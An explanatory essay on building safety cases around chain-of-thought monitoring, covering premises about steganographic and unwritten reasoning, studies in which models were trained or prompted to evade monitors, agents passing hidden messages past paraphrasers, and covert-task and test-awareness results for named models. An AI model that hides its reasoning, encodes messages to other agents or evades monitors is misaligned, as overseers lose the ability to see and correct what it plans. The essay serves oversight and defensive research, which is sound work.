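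The monitor still has to recognise the pieces. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, examine how a developer could construct a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They point out that a plan may be too complicated to identify as dangerous even if the model makes no attempt to disguise it. The goal is therefore desirable only if the monitor is competent, though it doesn't have to be perfect. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or the monitor catches it, its chance of success is

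P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)],

where both probabilities are for a single attempt. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of attempts, 5% succeed and the rest fail unnoticed. The agent's overall chance is then about 5.3%, or more if it learns from the unnoticed failures.

The goal doesn't protect against harms that take few steps, such as leaving out a security check, so the company also needs code review and restricted permissions. Pursuing the goal also means the company can't switch to a design that passes vectors instead of words, or save money by forcing the agent to compress its reasoning. A competitor that does both may end up with a cheaper or more capable agent.

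### Five premises

Any agent that comes out of training must repair the programs and fit an architecture in which long chains of reasoning pass through written tokens. The desired agent can satisfy these constraints, since reasoning models already repair software in plain language. But an agent with a code in its variable names can satisfy them too. The rationale has to explain why training would not produce that agent, and it rests on five premises:

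| Premise | Type of support | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The reward does not favour hidden messages | Incentive | Coded transcripts earn more than plain ones with the same content |
| 2. Training puts no pressure on the reasoning text | Incentive | The reward changes when somebody edits only the reasoning |
| 3. The agent has little ability to reason in a disguised code | Capability limit | A fine-tuned copy hides a long calculation in ordinary coding work, and later steps follow an error planted in it |
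| 4. The agent can do little reasoning without writing | Capability limit | A copy that can't write out its reasoning completes a realistic stand-in for the harm |
| 5. The tests would have caught a failure of the other premises | Behavioural tests and internal inspection | The tests miss a code that researchers planted |

Hidden messages don't appear to increase the reward here because nothing penalises plain words. A code could still increase it by being shorter if the company penalised length. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a code that saved 2,000 tokens would add 0.2 to the reward, as much as raising the agent's success rate by 20 percentage points. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Julian Schulz expects pressure on length to produce a compressed language rather than a disguised one.

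The literal claim that training puts no pressure on the reasoning is probably false for any commercial model. Training on answers can also affect the reasoning, and choosing training methods based on a monitor's findings adds some selection pressure. The company can hope to show that no reward code reads the reasoning and that the indirect pressure is weak.

To test whether the agent can encode its reasoning, Schulz recommends a method from Emmons and colleagues, who gave models increasing help with evading a monitor. They explained the monitoring, suggested ways to hide reasoning, provided private space for planning and used automated search to improve the strategies. Finally, they trained the models against the monitor, and with enough training the models evaded it completely. Schulz argues that if any prompt enables a widely deployed agent to evade its monitor, the developer must assume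 that the agent can do so, because it may encounter the same instructions in use. If the agent succeeds only after further training, the developer has to ask whether ordinary training exerted comparable pressure. Schulz regards a rigorous comparison as an open problem, so the premise about ability depends partly on the premises about incentives.

Schulz and colleagues give three possible reasons why nobody has observed steganographic reasoning in a production model: training hardly rewards it, models have too little control over their reasoning text, or the skill is hard to learn. The lack of known cases doesn't show which of these is responsible. If poor control has been the main obstacle, past experience is weak evidence about models like GPT-6 Astra, which control their text much better.

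The limit on unwritten reasoning must be measured indirectly, because nobody can count the dependent steps in a theft. Clymer and colleagues propose proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that an agent should be able to do if it could carry out the real attack. The agent attempts them without its chain of thought. To stop it from using its reply as a scratchpad, Schulz suggests allowing only a few tokens, or only code without comments. If a copy fine-tuned to answer without reasoning still fails, the task probably requires written reasoning. If the agent also fails easier versions of the tasks, there is a margin of safety in case its abilities improve after release. Anthropic concedes that it has not broadly assessed what Mythos Preview can do without extended thinking on the tasks most relevant to the company's list of threats.

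Tests can also underestimate how well a model hides things. Anthropic's covert-task tests put the secret in the prompt, and a model may find such a secret harder to hide than an aim it acquired in training. A model may also be good at judging when it can succeed, which an average score can obscure. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt a covert task only if it was confident of success. With the most effective version of this prompt, the model attempted only one SHADE-Arena task, and about 35% of its attempts at that task succeeded unnoticed. The same prompt lowered its success rate in another test, so the result may be a coincidence.

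### What still holds without each premise

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers can attach probabilities to the parts of a safety case. Suppose that each premise has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. The outcome to avoid is an agent that can get a long harmful plan past the monitor without the tests having revealed this. If F₁ to F₅ stand for the failures of the five premises, the outcome requires

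[((F₁ or F₂) and F₃) or F₄] and F₅.

Training must both favour a code and be able to teach it, whereas unwritten reasoning needs no code. The risk is 1.2% if nobody knows of a failure. It rises as follows if one premise is certainly false:

| False premise | What still holds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The reward does not favour hidden messages | A code would pay, but the agent probably can't learn one | 1.9% |
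| Training puts no pressure on the reasoning text | The agent may avoid mentioning misconduct, but a long plan still has to appear | 1.9% |
| The agent has little ability to reason in code | The agent could learn a code, but training gives it little reason to | 2.7% |
| The agent can do little reasoning without writing | The text is readable, but the agent doesn't have to write the plan in it | 10% |
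| The tests would have caught a failure | The arguments from incentives and ability hold, but nothing checks them | 12% |

The percentages are invented, but they show where the argument is fragile. The premises about incentives and the limit on coded reasoning support each other, but only the tests support the limit on unwritten reasoning.

The formula leaves out an agent that decides to write in code even though no reward ever favoured doing so. Schulz's roadmap lists this as a separate cause of encoded reasoning. Such an agent needs only the ability to write in code, so losing the limit on coded reasoning would be as serious as losing the limit on unwritten reasoning, and the risk in this example would be 10%.

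### How a premise failed at Anthropic

An error exposed some of Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward code, so the premise that training puts no pressure on the reasoning text was false, and for a long time nobody knew. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding an earlier error of this kind in Opus 4.6. Anthropic had a policy to support the premise but no adequate test of it. Redwood's proposed automated test, which edits only the reasoning, could have filled that gap. A developer can run it on every training environment before training starts.

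That test would have missed a deliberate exception. Anthropic says that it trained Mythos Preview on older models' transcripts, and that filters with access to the chain of thought had screened some of those transcripts. A filter can favour some kinds of reasoning over others without calculating a reward, so an audit also has to cover how the company selects its training data.

In the table above, this failure raises the risk only from 1.2% to 1.9%, because the calculation assumes that it doesn't affect the other premises. That assumption is probably wrong. A model that loses reward for certain thoughts gets practice in controlling its text, which makes tests based on that text less informative. Suppose the chance that the agent can reason in code rises from 10% to 30%, and the chance that the tests miss a failure rises from 10% to 50%. The risk is then 18.5%, nearly ten times the 1.9% in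 the table. Clymer and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems in which several AI models check one another. Because independent failures seldom coincide, the main danger is a single cause that produces several failures at once.

Anthropic's overall argument still held despite the error because it depended on several other things. For the theft of model weights, the harm in the worked story, Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would probably have to make its plan obvious in its extended thinking. But it rates monitoring of internal use as only a weak mitigating factor. It gives more weight to the absence of any sign of hidden goals and to its judgement that an escaped copy could do only limited damage.

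### Two agents trained together

Suppose the company now splits the job between two agents. One studies the bug and writes a note, and the other makes the repair from the note alone. Training rewards both agents when the repair passes the tests. The company limits the note to 200 tokens and, as a precaution, deducts reward for anything in it that seems unrelated to the bug.

Neither premise about incentives still holds. The length limit rewards compact codes, and the deduction rewards disguised ones. The company can keep each agent's chain of thought out of the reward, but it now grades the note. Both agents can also adapt to a code, as CycleGAN's two networks did.

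The limit on steganographic reasoning may still hold, but it no longer helps much because the agents need only steganographic messaging, which models learn far more easily.

The limit on unwritten reasoning still applies to each agent, but two agents can exceed it together by passing a hidden message. If each can complete ten dependent steps inside its network, one message lets them complete about twenty, so they could carry out a fifteen-step plan that neither could complete alone without writing some of it down. More messages might allow longer plans, although an agent that decodes one message, continues the calculation and hides the result in another is close to steganographic reasoning.

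Tests become less reliable too. Schulz's roadmap cites a 2024 study by Mathew and colleagues, which found that with enough optimisation pressure, two models can learn to pass hidden messages through a paraphraser meant to stop them.

Schulz suggests freezing some of the models, because a frozen model can't learn a new code and the others then have to write something it already understands. In one proposal, a model in training writes the start of the reasoning and a frozen model takes over at a random point. Training adjusts only the last step before the switch. This wouldn't stop every code, since a fixed model in the loan task already responded to the tone of the summaries. But a monitor from the same family as the frozen model would have a good chance of picking up the same signal. The drawback is that the frozen model never improves.

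Trusted KV caching, a related proposal in Schulz's roadmap, could strengthen the story for a single agent. A network normally stores internal records of earlier text and uses them as it writes each new token. Under this proposal, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning produces those records instead. The agent can then use only the frozen copy's representation of the earlier text, which should make it much harder to give words a private meaning. The agent could still use a code that it can decode within a single pass.

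### How the story compares with other safety cases

Schulz's roadmap starts from a finished model. Its safety case rests on two claims: that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and that a monitor will catch dangerous reasoning in the chain. Neither claim requires the text to be completely faithful. Irrelevant or misleading passages are acceptable as long as the model can't do the dangerous reasoning without the monitor noticing.

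A model's training history matters because tests of the finished model are not good enough on their own, and enough reinforcement learning can teach a model to evade its monitor. Schulz therefore also has to examine what might push training toward evasion. A training story starts with that question, so a developer can use it to change a reward or drop a length penalty before training begins. Schulz's roadmap is more useful for a model whose training records are missing or unreliable.

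Clymer and colleagues divide safety arguments into four types, illustrated by a robber and a diamond. The robber may be unable to steal the diamond (inability), locked in a cell (control) or unwilling to steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security service may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). The premise that the agent can do only limited reasoning without its scratchpad is an inability argument. Adding the monitor makes the whole story a control argument, because the setup is meant to protect the weights even if the agent wants to steal them. The premises about incentives resemble trustworthiness arguments based on a model's training, but they cover only how the agent will write. If people can't check the monitor's verdicts, the company is also relying on deference.

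Readable reasoning could in principle support a trustworthiness argument as well. If an agent can't fake good behaviour without planning it in writing, and never writes such a plan, then its good behaviour isn't fake. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought models were close to being able to scheme without writing. They expected models to find it harder to tell a trap from a real opportunity, because that could take several steps of logic. Mythos Preview's unwritten suspicions of being tested suggest that models can now do at least part of this without writing. Suspecting a test is easier than reliably identifying one, but the finding is a good reason not to treat a clean transcript as evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

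### Codes that nobody has thought of

The tests of whether the agent can reason in code cover only the codes researchers chose to try, and training may produce another. This gap doesn't affect the analysis of the reward, which applies to any code, or the limit on unwritten reasoning, which involves no code.

Schulz's roadmap classifies hidden reasoning using two questions intended to cover every case. The first is whether a reader can tell that the text contains something they don't understand. The second is whether they would understand it if the model explained it as clearly as possible. If the reader can't tell, the text is steganography. If they can tell and would understand the explanation, the model's language has drifted. If even the clearest explanation wouldn't help, the model is using concepts that people lack, which Schulz calls alien reasoning. A model can combine these, for example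 by disguising alien reasoning as ordinary text. The scheme is close to exhaustive because its questions are yes-or-no, but it doesn't help anyone detect a new code, since any disguised code that nobody has found counts as steganography.

The company can at least measure how well its tests work on codes the testers have never seen. One team invents codes and trains copies of the agent to use them, and another team runs the tests without knowing the codes. Suppose the first team invents 30 codes and the tests detect them all. If the tests missed 10% of such codes, the chance of detecting 30 in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the true miss rate is probably below 10%. This result applies only to codes like the ones the team invented. Reinforcement learning may produce different ones, so the company should also reward some copies for devising their own.

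Clymer and colleagues accept that it is hard to know whether a list of threats is complete. They recommend that outside experts prepare a "risk case" against the system, and that auditors withdraw their approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. Anthropic doesn't claim that its list of six threats is complete, but argues that those threats, together with others that share their risk factors and respond to the same precautions, cover the vast majority of the risk.

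A similar answer works for most unknown codes. For the agent to reason undetected in a code that nobody has listed, the code must still be worth using, learnable, and missed by the tests. The answer would fail for a code that was easy to learn and inconspicuous in almost any text, but Schulz and colleagues consider such a code unlikely. If somebody found one, the company could no longer assume that its agent couldn't reason in code, and neither could any other developer whose models could learn it.
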